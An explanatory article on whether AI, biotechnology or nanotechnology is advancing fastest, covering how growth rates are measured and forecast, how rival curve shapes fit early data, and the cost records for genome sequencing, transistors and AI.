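# Whether AI, biotechnology or nanotechnology is advancing fastest, and how rates of progress can be compared

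## The three fields and what "fastest" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make computers do things that otherwise take a human mind. Biotechnology is the practical use of living things and the molecules inside them. Nanotechnology works with matter at roughly the scale of molecules. Futurists have treated the three fields as a set since about 2000, and people often ask which is advancing fastest.

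Which field is advancing fastest depends on the measure used. A rate of progress is the yearly change in a stated measure of a technology, and the three fields share no natural measure. The price of reading a genome, a computer's score on an exam and the width of a machine part come in different units. The ranking also depends on the years compared and on what counts as part of each field, which is less settled than one might expect.

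### What each field counts as its own

*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* defines artificial intelligence as a computer's ability to perform some of the functions associated with the human brain, such as perceiving, reasoning, learning and solving problems. Policymakers wanted something more concrete, so the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, instead defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Chatbots, speech recognition and chess programs all qualify. The OECD's *What is AI?* acknowledges that there is no clear line between AI and other software. Where people draw the line in practice also changes. Optical character recognition, which turns a picture of a page into text, once counted as AI. Most people no longer think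 of it that way, although it still uses textbook AI methods. Such changes can make the field's past progress look slower than it was, because some of its finished work is no longer counted as AI.

Biotechnology has a firmer test because it must involve living material. The OECD defines it as the application of science and technology to living organisms, and to their parts, products and models, to produce knowledge, goods and services, a definition reproduced in Eurostat's *Glossary:Biotechnology* (2021). The field in this sense began with the gene-splicing experiments of the 1970s and now includes gene therapies, genetically modified crops and the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. *OECD Takes a Stab at Redefining Biotechnology and Nanotechnology* (Brennan, 2018) reports that in 2018 the OECD proposed adding large-scale DNA synthesis, gene editing and biorefining to its list of biotechnologies,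 along with more patent codes for identifying biotechnology patents. A count of those patents can therefore rise because inventors patented more or because the list grew.

The official American definition of nanotechnology is the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The scale matters because materials behave differently there. Some become stronger or conduct electricity better, and some change colour with size, as the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *About Nanotechnology* explains. The field is defined only by size. According to the OECD, as quoted by Brennan, nanotechnology can use any material and draw on any science, while biotechnology depends on biological material. Nanotechnology therefore overlaps with both of the other fields. DNA origami, in which strands of DNA fold themselves into designed shapes, is nanotechnology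 made of biological material. Computer chips had features smaller than 100 nanometres by 2006, so AI has been running on nanotechnology for two decades.

"Nanotechnology" also has a much narrower meaning, molecular manufacturing, which is the proposed building of products, including large ones, by machines that place atoms or molecules one at a time under precise control. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised this sense of the word in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. According to the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Drexler started in the late 1980s, researchers, businesses and funding agencies then began using the word for almost any control of matter at small scales. Scientists still dispute whether molecular manufacturing is possible. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which looked into the subject under the near-synonym "atomically precise manufacturing", classed carbon nanotubes,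 DNA origami and the scanning tunnelling microscope as nanotechnology but not as molecular manufacturing, because none of them can be programmed to make large objects. Much of the disagreement about how fast nanotechnology is moving comes from people using the two meanings without saying which.

### Where the comparison came from

Bill Joy (2000), chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the three-way grouping famous with *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the magazine *Wired* that warned of the dangers of "genetics, nanotechnology, and robotics (GNR)". Joy grouped the three because engineered organisms, tiny machines and robots might all copy themselves, and because small groups could misuse them with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons require. His argument does not depend on the three advancing at similar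 rates.

Joy traced the worry to a conversation in a hotel bar in 1998 with Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of a reading machine for the blind, who was predicting that technological change would speed up. Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* has a chapter called "GNR: Three Overlapping Revolutions". In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) wrote that the R stood mainly for artificial intelligence "in all its variations". He said that genetics was already under way, that the full realization of nanotechnology would lag it by about a decade, and that AI would matter most. Speed was central to his case, which rested on a "law of accelerating returns", the claim that technological progress is exponential and that the rate of change itself increases.

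An older question at the Foresight Institute's meetings was whether nanotechnology or AI would come first. *Nanotech and AI*, an undated post from the institute, calls the question "perennial" and dates it to the first conference, twenty years earlier. Kurzweil called it a chicken-and-egg problem because each technology could produce the other. A sufficiently capable AI could solve the remaining design problems of molecular manufacturing. Nanotechnology could supply the computing hardware for AI, and microscopic robots could scan the brain in enough detail to copy how it works. Kurzweil guessed that nanotechnology would come first, around 2025, followed by human-level AI in 2029. The post's guess was that AI would come first, in about a decade, with "real nanotech" a decade after that.

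This question is about arrival rather than speed, since a field can arrive first either because it is moving faster or because it had less far to go. The Foresight writer also noted that the automated design systems predicted in *Engines of Creation* had appeared, but engineers had stopped calling them AI, which makes AI's progress harder to compare with that of the other fields. In the 1990s the writer had built a program that designed microprocessors from a description of the instructions they should carry out, and even then people were beginning to call that "design automation".

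### Five meanings of "fastest"

When somebody calls a field the fastest-moving, they may have any of these in mind:

- Growth of inputs: the money, computation and researchers going into the field.
- Improvement in cost or performance: how much cheaper or better a given product gets.
- New abilities: things that nobody could do before.
- Diffusion: the spread of a technology into actual use.
- Effect on people's lives: longer or healthier lives, higher incomes, less drudgery, or harm.

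These are only loosely connected, and more funding does not necessarily lead to better lives. Stanford University points out that after scientists show something is possible, engineers still have to make it work reliably, and then it has to be affordable, manufacturable and acceptable to the public. Any of these requirements can cause long delays. Gutenberg had a printing press in the 1450s, but successful newspapers did not appear until more than 150 years later. They became profitable because Dutch printers decided to use less paper, not because type had improved.

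In AI, models can become more capable without products becoming more useful. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Arvind Narayanan based on work with Sayash Kapoor, separates methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. A large language model (a program trained to predict text, on which chatbots are built) belongs to the methods stage. An AI code editor is a product built on one, individuals who make simple apps with it are early adopters, and wider adaptation comes later. Most published tests measure the model, and Narayanan objects that they do not show whether the products are useful. A steep rise in test scores therefore does not show how quickly AI is spreading. Inputs such as computing power can also be a poor guide to ability. Stanford University cites the language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025 as a reminder that success does not always require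 the most advanced computing resources.

In biotechnology, ability can run years ahead of diffusion. Casgevy is a gene-editing therapy for two inherited blood disorders, severe sickle cell disease and a form of beta thalassaemia in which patients depend on transfusions. The United Kingdom was the first country to authorise it, in 2023. *Vertex wins MHRA backing for wider Casgevy use* (Pinching, 2026) reports that the British regulator extended it to children aged 5 to 11 only in November 2026, with an agreement on who would pay. By then, the ability to treat the disorders this way had existed for at least three years. Diffusion also varies by place. Americans widely eat genetically modified food, while most Europeans do not because of safety worries, so a single figure for how fast biotechnology spreads would hide large regional differences.

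Nanotechnology ranks differently by funding than by progress towards atomically precise manufacturing, the ability that made the field famous. The 2015 US federal budget provided more than $1.5 billion for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which would have put the field high in a ranking by funding. Yet hardly any of that money had a bearing on how close Drexler's machines were. Open Philanthropy found no focused research effort towards atomically precise manufacturing at the time, only work on nearer goals that might turn out to help. The Foresight writer saw the same thing happen in AI, on a different timescale. A grand vision brought in money, and most of the people the money attracted worked on something more immediate.

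### The arithmetic of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, as in 10, 20, 30, 40. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period, as in 10, 20, 40, 80, so its percentage rate is constant. Percentages have no units, so they allow a comparison between measures as different as dollars per genome and calculations per second.

Mathematicians write exponential growth as

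y(t) = y(0) × exp(kt)

where y(0) is the starting value, t is the time in years, and exp(kt) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power kt. The constant k is the logarithmic rate. Three conversions follow from it. The measure grows by a factor of exp(k) each year, its percentage growth is exp(k) − 1, and its doubling time is 0.693/k years, because 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. With k = 0.50 a year, the yearly factor is 1.65, the growth is 65% a year, and the doubling time is 1.4 years.

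| Logarithmic rate k (per year) | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 13.9 years | 1.6 times |
| 0.10 | 11% | 6.9 years | 2.7 times |
| 0.35 | 42% | 2.0 years | 33 times |
| 0.50 | 65% | 1.4 years | 148 times |
| 1.00 | 172% | 0.7 years | 22,000 times |

The row for 0.35 is about the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years. k and the annual percentage are easy to confuse, but they are nearly equal only when growth is slow. A k of 0.50 means growth of 65% a year, while growth of 50% a year means a k of 0.41.

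Falling costs work the same way, except that k is negative. If k is −0.50, each year's cost is 0.61 times the previous year's, a fall of 39%, and the cost halves every 1.4 years. "Buyers get 65% more per dollar each year" and "the price falls 39% a year" describe the same rate. A reader who sees the first figure for AI and the second for biotechnology could easily conclude that one is advancing faster.

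The value of k is the natural logarithm of the ratio between two observations, divided by the number of years between them. Joy expected the mass-produced computers of 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, and dividing that by 30 years gives a k of 0.46, or a doubling every year and a half.

The choice of measure can change the answer even when the facts are the same. Kurzweil estimated that key parts in technology were shrinking more than fourfold per decade in length, or about a hundredfold in volume. This gives a k of 0.15 and a halving time of 4.5 years for length, but a k of 0.46 and a halving time of 1.5 years for volume. An advocate of nanotechnology can therefore triple the field's apparent rate of progress by quoting volume instead of length.

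Charts of these trends usually have a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth makes a straight line on such a chart, and a higher k makes the line steeper. Linear growth makes a curve that flattens out. Most of this is hard to see on an ordinary scale, because almost any exponential looks flat for years and then seems to shoot up, and the apparent moment of take-off depends mostly on how tall the chart is.

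### Fast growth from a long way off

A high percentage growth rate does not indicate how large the starting amount was. Revenue from Casgevy rose nearly sixfold in a year to $99 million in the third quarter of 2026, as reported in The Biotech Times' *CRISPR Therapeutics posts $99m CASGEVY quarter as pipeline advances* (2026). At that rate, revenue doubles about every five months, far faster than Moore's law. But quarterly revenue grew by only about $82 million, less than a medicine with $10 billion in quarterly sales would add by growing 1%.

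The time a technology takes to become useful is the logarithm of the ratio between the useful level and its current level, divided by its exponential growth rate, k. Suppose one technology is at a millionth of the useful level and doubles every year, while another is at half the useful level and doubles every ten years. The slower one becomes useful in ten years, but the faster one takes about twenty and is still only about halfway there a year before the end.

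Molecular manufacturing shows how large such gaps can be. Open Philanthropy's list of the capabilities Drexler proposed includes assembling a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, a little less than three hours. A kilogram of carbon holds about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so the machinery would have to place some 5 × 10²¹ of them every second. A laboratory instrument that started at one atom a second and improved by 65% a year, which would be fast in most industries, would take about a century to reach that rate. After fifty years, it could make about 14 billionths of a gram in the same three hours.

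Drexler's supporters would object that nobody expects to reach the target by speeding up one instrument. The same list includes production systems that double their own capital stock in under 10,000 seconds. Starting at one atom a second, such a system would complete the 72 doublings needed to reach the target in little more than eight days. On that view, the years of slow laboratory progress can't be used to predict what happens after the first such system works, and the main uncertainty is whether anyone can build it.

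## How to tell exponential growth from a merely fast advance

A growth rate such as 65% a year describes past growth. Forecasters also have to assume a shape for the curve, and over a decade or two that shape often matters more than the rate.

Slow growth can be exponential, although in everyday speech the word often means little more than "fast". Average American corn yields have risen by about 2% a year since 1950, according to the energy scholar Vaclav Smil in IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse*. If that percentage has been steady, the growth is exponential, with a doubling time of 35 years. A measure that rises tenfold in one year and then stays flat has advanced much faster, but not exponentially.

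### Five shapes and their forecasts

In the table, y(0), t and k mean the same as before, and b, C and J are constants. M is a ceiling, t₀ is the date when the logistic curve reaches half of M, and T is the date when the hyperbolic curve becomes infinite.

| Shape | Formula for y(t) | What comes next | On a logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y(0) + bt | The same amount every year | A curve that flattens out |
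| Exponential | y(0) × exp(kt) | The same percentage every year | A straight line |
| Logistic (S-curve) | M / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀))) | A falling percentage, then a standstill near M | A straight line that bends over to the horizontal |
| Hyperbolic | C / (T − t) | A rising percentage, then infinity at T | A curve that bends upwards |
| Single jump | y(0) × exp(kt), multiplied by J after the jump | The old percentage, from a higher level | Two parallel lines with a step between them |

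In exponential growth, each year's gain is proportional to the level already reached, while in logistic growth it is also proportional to the room left below a ceiling. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, gives the example of rabbits in a fenced field. While the rabbits are few, nearly all the grass is free and their numbers grow exponentially. Growth is fastest when the population reaches half the ceiling, and then it slows.

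In hyperbolic growth, the gain in each period rises more than in proportion to the level, for example with its square. Some people expect this of AI. If AI systems took over AI research, they would speed up their own improvement, and the growth rate would rise with the level reached. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) discusses this possibility alongside slower ones.

The best-known hyperbolic forecast is from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which fitted a hyperbolic curve to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates and got an infinite number of people on Friday, 13 November 2026. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported in 1960 that Heinz von Foerster did not believe this would happen. A mathematical biologist interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) said that the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper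 gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

A hyperbola of this kind doubles in half the time left before the date at which it reaches infinity. Its doubling time was therefore 33 years in 1960, about five years in 2016 and about five months at the end of 2025. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the date, the population was ahead of the forecast. The formula held only until the 1990s, according to Shendruk (2026) in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. A curve can therefore fit two millennia of data and predict the next three decades well, but still have the wrong shape.

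A different mistake is to count a single jump as part of steady growth. Suppose a technology improves at k = 0.35 a year, about the pace of Moore's law, and one invention makes it ten times better overnight. Measured over five years that include the jump, k is 0.81 and the doubling time is ten months. The underlying doubling time is still two years, and a forecast at the higher rate would hold only if a similar invention came along every five years.

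### Early data fit several curves

Suppose an exponential curve and a logistic curve both start at 1 and have a growth constant of k = 0.5 per year, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Exponential ÷ logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 148 | 129 | 1.15 |
| 14 | 1,097 | 523 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 22,026 | 957 | 23 |

For six years the curves stay within 2% of each other, a gap smaller than the measurement error in most records of technology. With a ceiling of 10,000, they would still be at 148 and 146 in year 10. Early data therefore contain almost no information about the ceiling.

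Real analysts have a harder task than the table suggests, because they don't know k in advance. An exponential with k = 0.486 also starts at 1, meets the logistic in year 10 and stays within 7% of it in between. With slightly noisy data, anyone would accept it as a good fit. But its value for year 20 is about 16,700, more than seventeen times the logistic's.

Modis suggests that nobody could confuse an exponential curve with a logistic one once the gap between them reaches 15%. The logistic is then at 13% of its ceiling, so about sevenfold growth is still to come. This rule is for clean data. Both curves fit the growth of American oil production about equally well from 1859 to 1951, and Modis found that they diverged only when cumulative production had reached around 20% of its estimated ceiling.

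AI research has the same problem. Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), which tests AI systems, measures their time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes with 50% success. METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve, a type of sigmoid (S-shaped curve), to METR's results for 15 leading models. It dated the curve's midpoint to 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth was already slowing. The logistic curve had about a twelfth of the exponential's mean squared error. But the paper minimised errors in the horizon itself, so the few longest horizons dominated the fit, whereas METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon. The paper acknowledges that the two errors are not directly comparable, and that data alone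 cannot rule out either shape. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts that the next model released had a longer horizon than the logistic curve predicted.

These data are very noisy. *How to game the METR plot* cites a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is eleven times the bottom, whereas the two curves in the worked example differ by only a factor of two in year 14, after the logistic has passed its midpoint.

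Another reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four curve shapes fitted the data about equally well. The exponential was projected to reach tasks that take a person 125 years in mid-2032, and an accelerating curve was projected to reach them at the end of 2029. The curve with a ceiling almost never reached tasks that take a person one month. The analyst also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but the data barely moved that date from the one set by the starting assumptions.

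### Surprises that last

A forecaster who cannot tell the curves apart can still estimate how wrong a simple forecast is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the cost of many technologies, with a model known as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, and the drift μ is the average yearly change in that logarithm. The last term, n(t), is that year's random deviation from μ, with mean zero and standard deviation K.

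The usual alternative is to draw a straight line through the logarithms and treat every departure from it as temporary. After an unexpectedly cheap year, a forecaster who trusts the line expects the cost to return to it. In the random walk the cost has no line to return to. Next year's cost starts from this year's, so every surprise stays in the total:

y(t) = y(0) + μt + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t)

A breakthrough therefore produces the single jump shown in the table above. The cost drops suddenly, doesn't rebound, and then keeps falling at its old average rate. This seems right for most inventions, since manufacturers rarely forget a better method.

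Because surprises accumulate, forecasts get worse with distance even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. Farmer and Lafond derived the size of the error:

Ξ(τ) = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the expected squared error of the forecast, in units of the estimated variance of one year's surprise. τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. Inside the bracket, the term τ accounts for future surprises. The term τ²/m accounts for error in estimating the drift from a short record, because a slightly wrong slope makes the forecast worse with each year ahead. The fraction in front corrects for having to estimate K as well, and the formula works only when m is greater than 3.

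For a forecast ten years ahead based on five past changes, Ξ is 60. The typical error is K times the square root of Ξ, or 7.7 times K. If K is 0.1, the forecast cost is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.2. With sixteen past changes, that factor falls to 1.5.

To test the formula, they collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. From each possible past date, they used only the five previous yearly changes to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good years tended to follow good years, which the simple model leaves out. When they allowed for this, the size of the errors matched as well, but they had chosen the strength of the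 effect to fit the errors. The weaker effect they estimated directly from the cost records did not explain the errors. In the longest forecasts, progress also tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

The test is good evidence that a technology's cost usually keeps changing at the same percentage rate, within error margins that a forecaster can state beforehand. But the 53 technologies include many industrial chemicals, some computer hardware, only one record from genomics, and no AI systems or nanoscale machines. The selection also matters, because crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity were among the 13 other technologies that failed to qualify.

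Technologies that improved faster were less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, K, the measure of unpredictability, was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement. Milk in the United States had a rate of 0.02 and a K of 0.02, while transistors had a rate of 0.50 and a K of 0.24. DNA sequencing improved fastest and was the least predictable. Farmer and Lafond had not expected this correlation. They guessed that investors may be trading risk against return, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

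The order of the fastest-improving technologies could therefore easily change. Suppose the costs of two technologies have fallen at logarithmic rates of 0.50 and 0.40 for sixteen years. If each has the K implied by the fitted line and their surprises are independent, then under the random walk model the slower one has about a one-in-three chance of improving more over the next ten years.

### The choice of unit

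If y grows as exp(kt), its logarithm grows linearly, as kt. The same record is therefore exponential in one unit and linear in another if the second unit is the logarithm of the first. Switching from length to volume changes only k, so the growth stays exponential.

This does little harm where the unit has a meaning of its own. When the price per kilowatt-hour halves, the same money buys twice as much electricity, so it makes sense to say that the cost has halved. Even then, quality can change as well as price. Farmer and Lafond consider electricity a favourable case, although cleaner and safer power stations cost more to build. They consider television sets an unfavourable one, because a modern set is much better than an old one. They regard the lack of units that keep their meaning over time as a problem throughout technological forecasting.

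Ability is harder to measure. An exam score cannot pass 100%, so exam scores have to level off however fast the candidates improve. Statistical methods can combine many exams into one open-ended scale, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses such a scale to project that AI ability will reach about 4.4 units by October 2028. The zero point of such a scale is arbitrary, however. A rise from 1 to 2 looks like a doubling, but adding 100 to every score makes it a rise of about 1% without changing the order of the models or the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

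*From AGI to ASI* notes that exponential growth in the computation behind AI may lead to exponential growth in ability, linear growth, or something in between, depending on how quickly returns diminish. Two people can therefore agree on every measurement but disagree about whether AI is improving exponentially, because one is judging by computation or task length and the other by something closer to skill.

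### A checklist

Four precautions catch most of these mistakes.

1. Fix the measure and the years before looking at the result. Modis fitted one S-curve to world population since 1950 and got a ceiling of around 9 billion. He fitted another to the whole period since the year 0 and got 1,750 billion, with an uncertainty of up to 75%.

2. Plot the record on a logarithmic scale and look for bends and steps. A high correlation with a straight line is not enough, because a gently bending curve can have one too. Modis makes this complaint about Kurzweil's chart of the American economy. A logistic curve fitted the same data about three times better by a standard measure of error.

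3. Compare rival curves on data they have not seen. A logistic curve has more adjustable constants than an exponential, so it can nearly always get closer to the points already on the chart. Hiding the last few years, fitting each curve to the rest and then scoring the forecasts is a fairer contest.

4. Look for a mechanism and a ceiling. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, and an engineer can work out roughly how fast a given type of engine will go. Without such a reason, "every exponential ends" gives no date. Astral Codex Ten cites energy forecasters who repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to level off, while it carried on at the same rate.

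For a trend that nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten suggests Lindy's law, which predicts that the trend will last about as long again as it already has. In the usual form of the rule, a trend that has run for A years has a probability of A/(A + s) of lasting at least another s years. Dating the current run of AI progress from 2019 gives an even chance of at least seven more years and a 22% chance of an end within two. The rule is crude and its result depends on the start date, but it keeps people from assuming that progress must slow now.

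### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Ray Kurzweil (2001) accepts that every individual technology follows an S-curve but claims that their combined progress does not. He argues that people use the best tools of one stage to build the next, so returns such as computing speed per dollar grow exponentially. Success also attracts more money, which raises the growth rate. Each method, which he calls a paradigm, eventually exhausts its potential, and engineers then move to a new one and growth continues.

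His main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The earliest used electromechanical parts, and later ones used relays, then vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The points bend upwards on a logarithmic chart.

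Kurzweil assumes, in a simple model, that the computing power a dollar buys is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to that computing power. Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to its current level, which makes its growth exponential. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises exponentially too. Unlike a hyperbola, this "double exponential" never becomes infinite at a finite date, and Kurzweil says that his Singularity, a period of change too fast for unaided humans to follow, involves no mathematical infinity. The curve he fitted has a doubling time of about four years in 1900 and fourteen months in 2000. Extended to 2026, it gives a doubling time of ten or eleven months.

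The conclusion depends heavily on those proportions. If doubling computing power speeds up the growth of knowledge by only 41%, because people still have to run experiments and build factories, then knowledge grows as the square of time and its percentage growth falls every year. A good fit to past data on computers does not show which assumption will hold in the future, and it is even weaker evidence about medicine or molecular machinery.

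Many S-curves also combine into one exponential only under certain conditions. If every new method multiplies performance by a factor F and a new one arrives every D years, the long-run k is ln(F)/D. A tenfold gain every 6.6 years would give the pace of Moore's law. If each method instead adds a fixed amount, performance rises in a straight line, and if the gains shrink or the waits lengthen, growth slows down. Ge and colleagues proved a version of this for AI by multiplying together a fixed number of evenly spaced S-curves. The product grows exponentially at first. Its percentage growth rate then declines as one curve after another levels off, and growth stops after the last, so the exponential continues only while people keep finding new methods.

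Kurzweil knew the standard objection that exponential growth stops when resources run out, as it does when rabbits in a new habitat run out of food. He replied that technology draws on two "relatively unbounded" resources, which are the better tools that each stage provides and the variety of human ingenuity and market conditions. In his models, the physical limits of matter and energy are more than a century away. The history of flight is a problem for this reply. Airspeed records rose through three or four generations of engine, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because, according to Astral Codex Ten, nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop the next one. Aircraft designers had plenty of ingenuity and better computers every year, but a new method also needs someone willing to pay for it.

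### The critics and the long records

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re*, asked whether such trends amount to connecting arbitrarily chosen milestones. Kurzweil replied, in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, that the trends became clearer as he added more points, and that nobody could seriously imagine a calculating device from 1901 offering better value for money than one from 2001. This defends the computing chart well, since each point is a machine with a speed and a price. It does not cover Kurzweil's broader claim that the time between paradigm shifts in technology as a whole halves every decade, because somebody has to decide what counts as a shift.

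Modis argues that when products replace one another faster than they used to, the technology behind them may be nearly exhausted, whereas Kurzweil would see a sign of acceleration. In Modis's account, a large S-curve consists of smaller ones, which are longest in the middle and shortest near the beginning and the end. The size of the improvement from each product to the next could show which interpretation is right, since Modis's scheme implies that later products bring smaller gains and are replaced sooner.

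Modis has also tried to measure change as a whole. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) lists 14 milestones, from the control of fire to AI, and assumes that they are equally important. On that assumption, the sooner a milestone was followed by the next, the more complexity it added. His fitted curve peaks at about the present. It predicts another cluster of advances around 2050, probably in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing, but this cluster would add less complexity than AI did.

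This is weak evidence for ranking the fields, since Modis concedes that the choice of milestones is subjective and calls the method approximate. His forecasts also have a mixed record. In an earlier update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he pointed out that an exponential trend would have produced milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. His logistic curve predicted the next one in about 2033, but the 2026 list, which uses a different set of events, dates the AI milestone to 2023.

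Smil calculated in "Moore's Curse" that most of the technologies that feed, move and power people improve by 1.5 to 3% a year, and he blames microchips for making the public expect more. Indoor lighting became 2.6% more efficient a year between 1881 and 2014, and the energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell by 1.7% a year between 1950 and 2010. *What's so funny 'bout peace, love, and exponential economic growth?*, from Faster, Please!, reports that he has since described exponential growth outside information technology as hype. But a steady 2% a year is also exponential. His figures count against the expectation that everything will improve as fast as microchips, but they don't show whether slower technologies also improve exponentially.

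An average growth rate between a first and a last year cannot show whether growth was exponential. Smil's example of travel between continents shows why. Speeds rose from 35 kilometres an hour for the ocean liners of 1900 to 885 for the Boeing 707 in 1958, or 5.6% a year, and have hardly changed since. The average from 1900 to 2014 would be about 2.9% a year, which is too low for the years before 1958 and too high for the years after.

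Farmer and Lafond's year-by-year records are better evidence on this point, and they partly support Kurzweil. Steady percentage improvement is common well outside computing. Solar modules became about 10% cheaper a year from 1980, and many industrial chemicals improved by 5 to 10% a year over the periods recorded. But coal costs about the same after inflation as it did in 1890, and American nuclear electricity became more expensive. Farmer and Lafond excluded some technologies, including corn, whose yields rose steadily in Smil's account. Corn's price fell by about 2% a year on average, but it varied so much that they could not rule out that there was no trend.

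There is less evidence in the records for a general acceleration. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computing improved faster than exponentially over long spans, as Kurzweil's chart shows, and they suggest that Moore's law may hold only as an approximation over 50 years or less. But their own long-range forecasts, which assumed a constant rate, slightly overestimated progress. The logarithmic rates of the 53 improving technologies ranged from 0.01 to 0.84, so a technology can improve exponentially and still take from ten months to seventy years to halve in cost.

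## Cost records for DNA, chips and AI

The closest thing to a like-for-like comparison between fields is the cost over time of a fixed unit of output, such as a sequenced genome, a transistor or an answer from an AI model. But it is hard to keep the unit fixed. A genome from a 2026 machine is not quite the same product as one from 2001, and an AI model that equals an older one on a test may be worse at things the test leaves out.

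### Electronics, chemicals and genomes

Farmer and Lafond, whose 53 cost records were used earlier to test forecasts, also report each technology's average yearly rate of cost decline and its noise, K, the typical size of a year's deviation from that rate. DNA sequencing (reading the order of the chemical letters in DNA) comes first with a logarithmic rate of 0.84, a fall in cost of 57% a year. Hard disks follow at 0.58, transistors at 0.50 and DRAM, the working memory of a computer, at 0.45. Technologies outside electronics and genomics improved much more slowly. Solar modules improved at 0.10, and among the industrial chemicals only polyester fibre, at 0.12, improved faster.

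Sequencing's lead is uncertain because its cost changes erratically and its record is short. Its K is 0.83, against 0.32 for hard disks and 0.24 for transistors. A surprise of one standard deviation changes the cost of sequencing by a factor of 2.3 in a single year, and the cost of transistors by a factor of 1.3. The sequencing record also contains just 12 yearly changes, compared with 37 for transistors. The standard error of an average rate is K divided by the square root of the number of changes, which gives rates of 0.84 ± 0.24 for sequencing, 0.58 ± 0.07 for hard disks and 0.50 ± 0.04 for transistors. The gap between sequencing and hard disks is therefore about one standard error.

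The records also come from different periods. The chemical prices come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, and the sequencing record starts in 2001. The transistor prices stop around 2005, so they don't show how fast transistors are getting cheaper today. Comparing polyester at 0.12 with DNA at 0.84 therefore means comparing the chemical industry of the mid-twentieth century with the genomics of the 2000s.

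Transistor prices fell at a rate of 0.50, which is faster than Moore's law in its usual form. That form counts transistors per chip and has a rate of about 0.35. People who compare a technology with "Moore's law" normally use the slower rate, which makes that technology look better by comparison.

### The genome record in three stretches

The sequencing figures come from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funded. *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, by Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, contains the whole record. A human-sized genome cost $95.3 million in September 2001, $7.15 million in October 2007, $7,743 in October 2011 and $525 in May 2022.

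These four figures give three very different rates. From 2001 to 2007 the cost fell 13.3-fold in 6.08 years, an annual rate of 0.43 (the natural logarithm of 13.3, divided by 6.08). Over the next four years it fell 923-fold, a rate of 1.71, which halves the cost every five months. Over the last ten and a half years it fell 15-fold, a rate of 0.25, which halves the cost every 2.7 years.

The first break clearly comes from a change in sequencing method. Until October 2007 the record covers Sanger sequencing, an older method that reads DNA in stretches of 500 to 600 letters. From January 2008 it covers "second-generation" machines, which read much shorter pieces but very many at once. The cost of sequencing a genome fell 21-fold between October 2007 and October 2008. The slowdown around 2011 was more gradual, and another analyst could reasonably date it a year later.

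Much of the decline even in the slow stretch came between April and July 2015, when the cost dropped from $4,211 to $1,363 as the HiSeq X Ten, a system from the dominant manufacturer Illumina, came into use. Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that its chemistry was largely unchanged and that the gain came from running many instruments in parallel. Without that quarter, the rate is 0.15, a halving every four and a half years, which is not far from the rate for solar modules. On a logarithmic chart, this is the single jump described earlier, a step between two nearly parallel lines.

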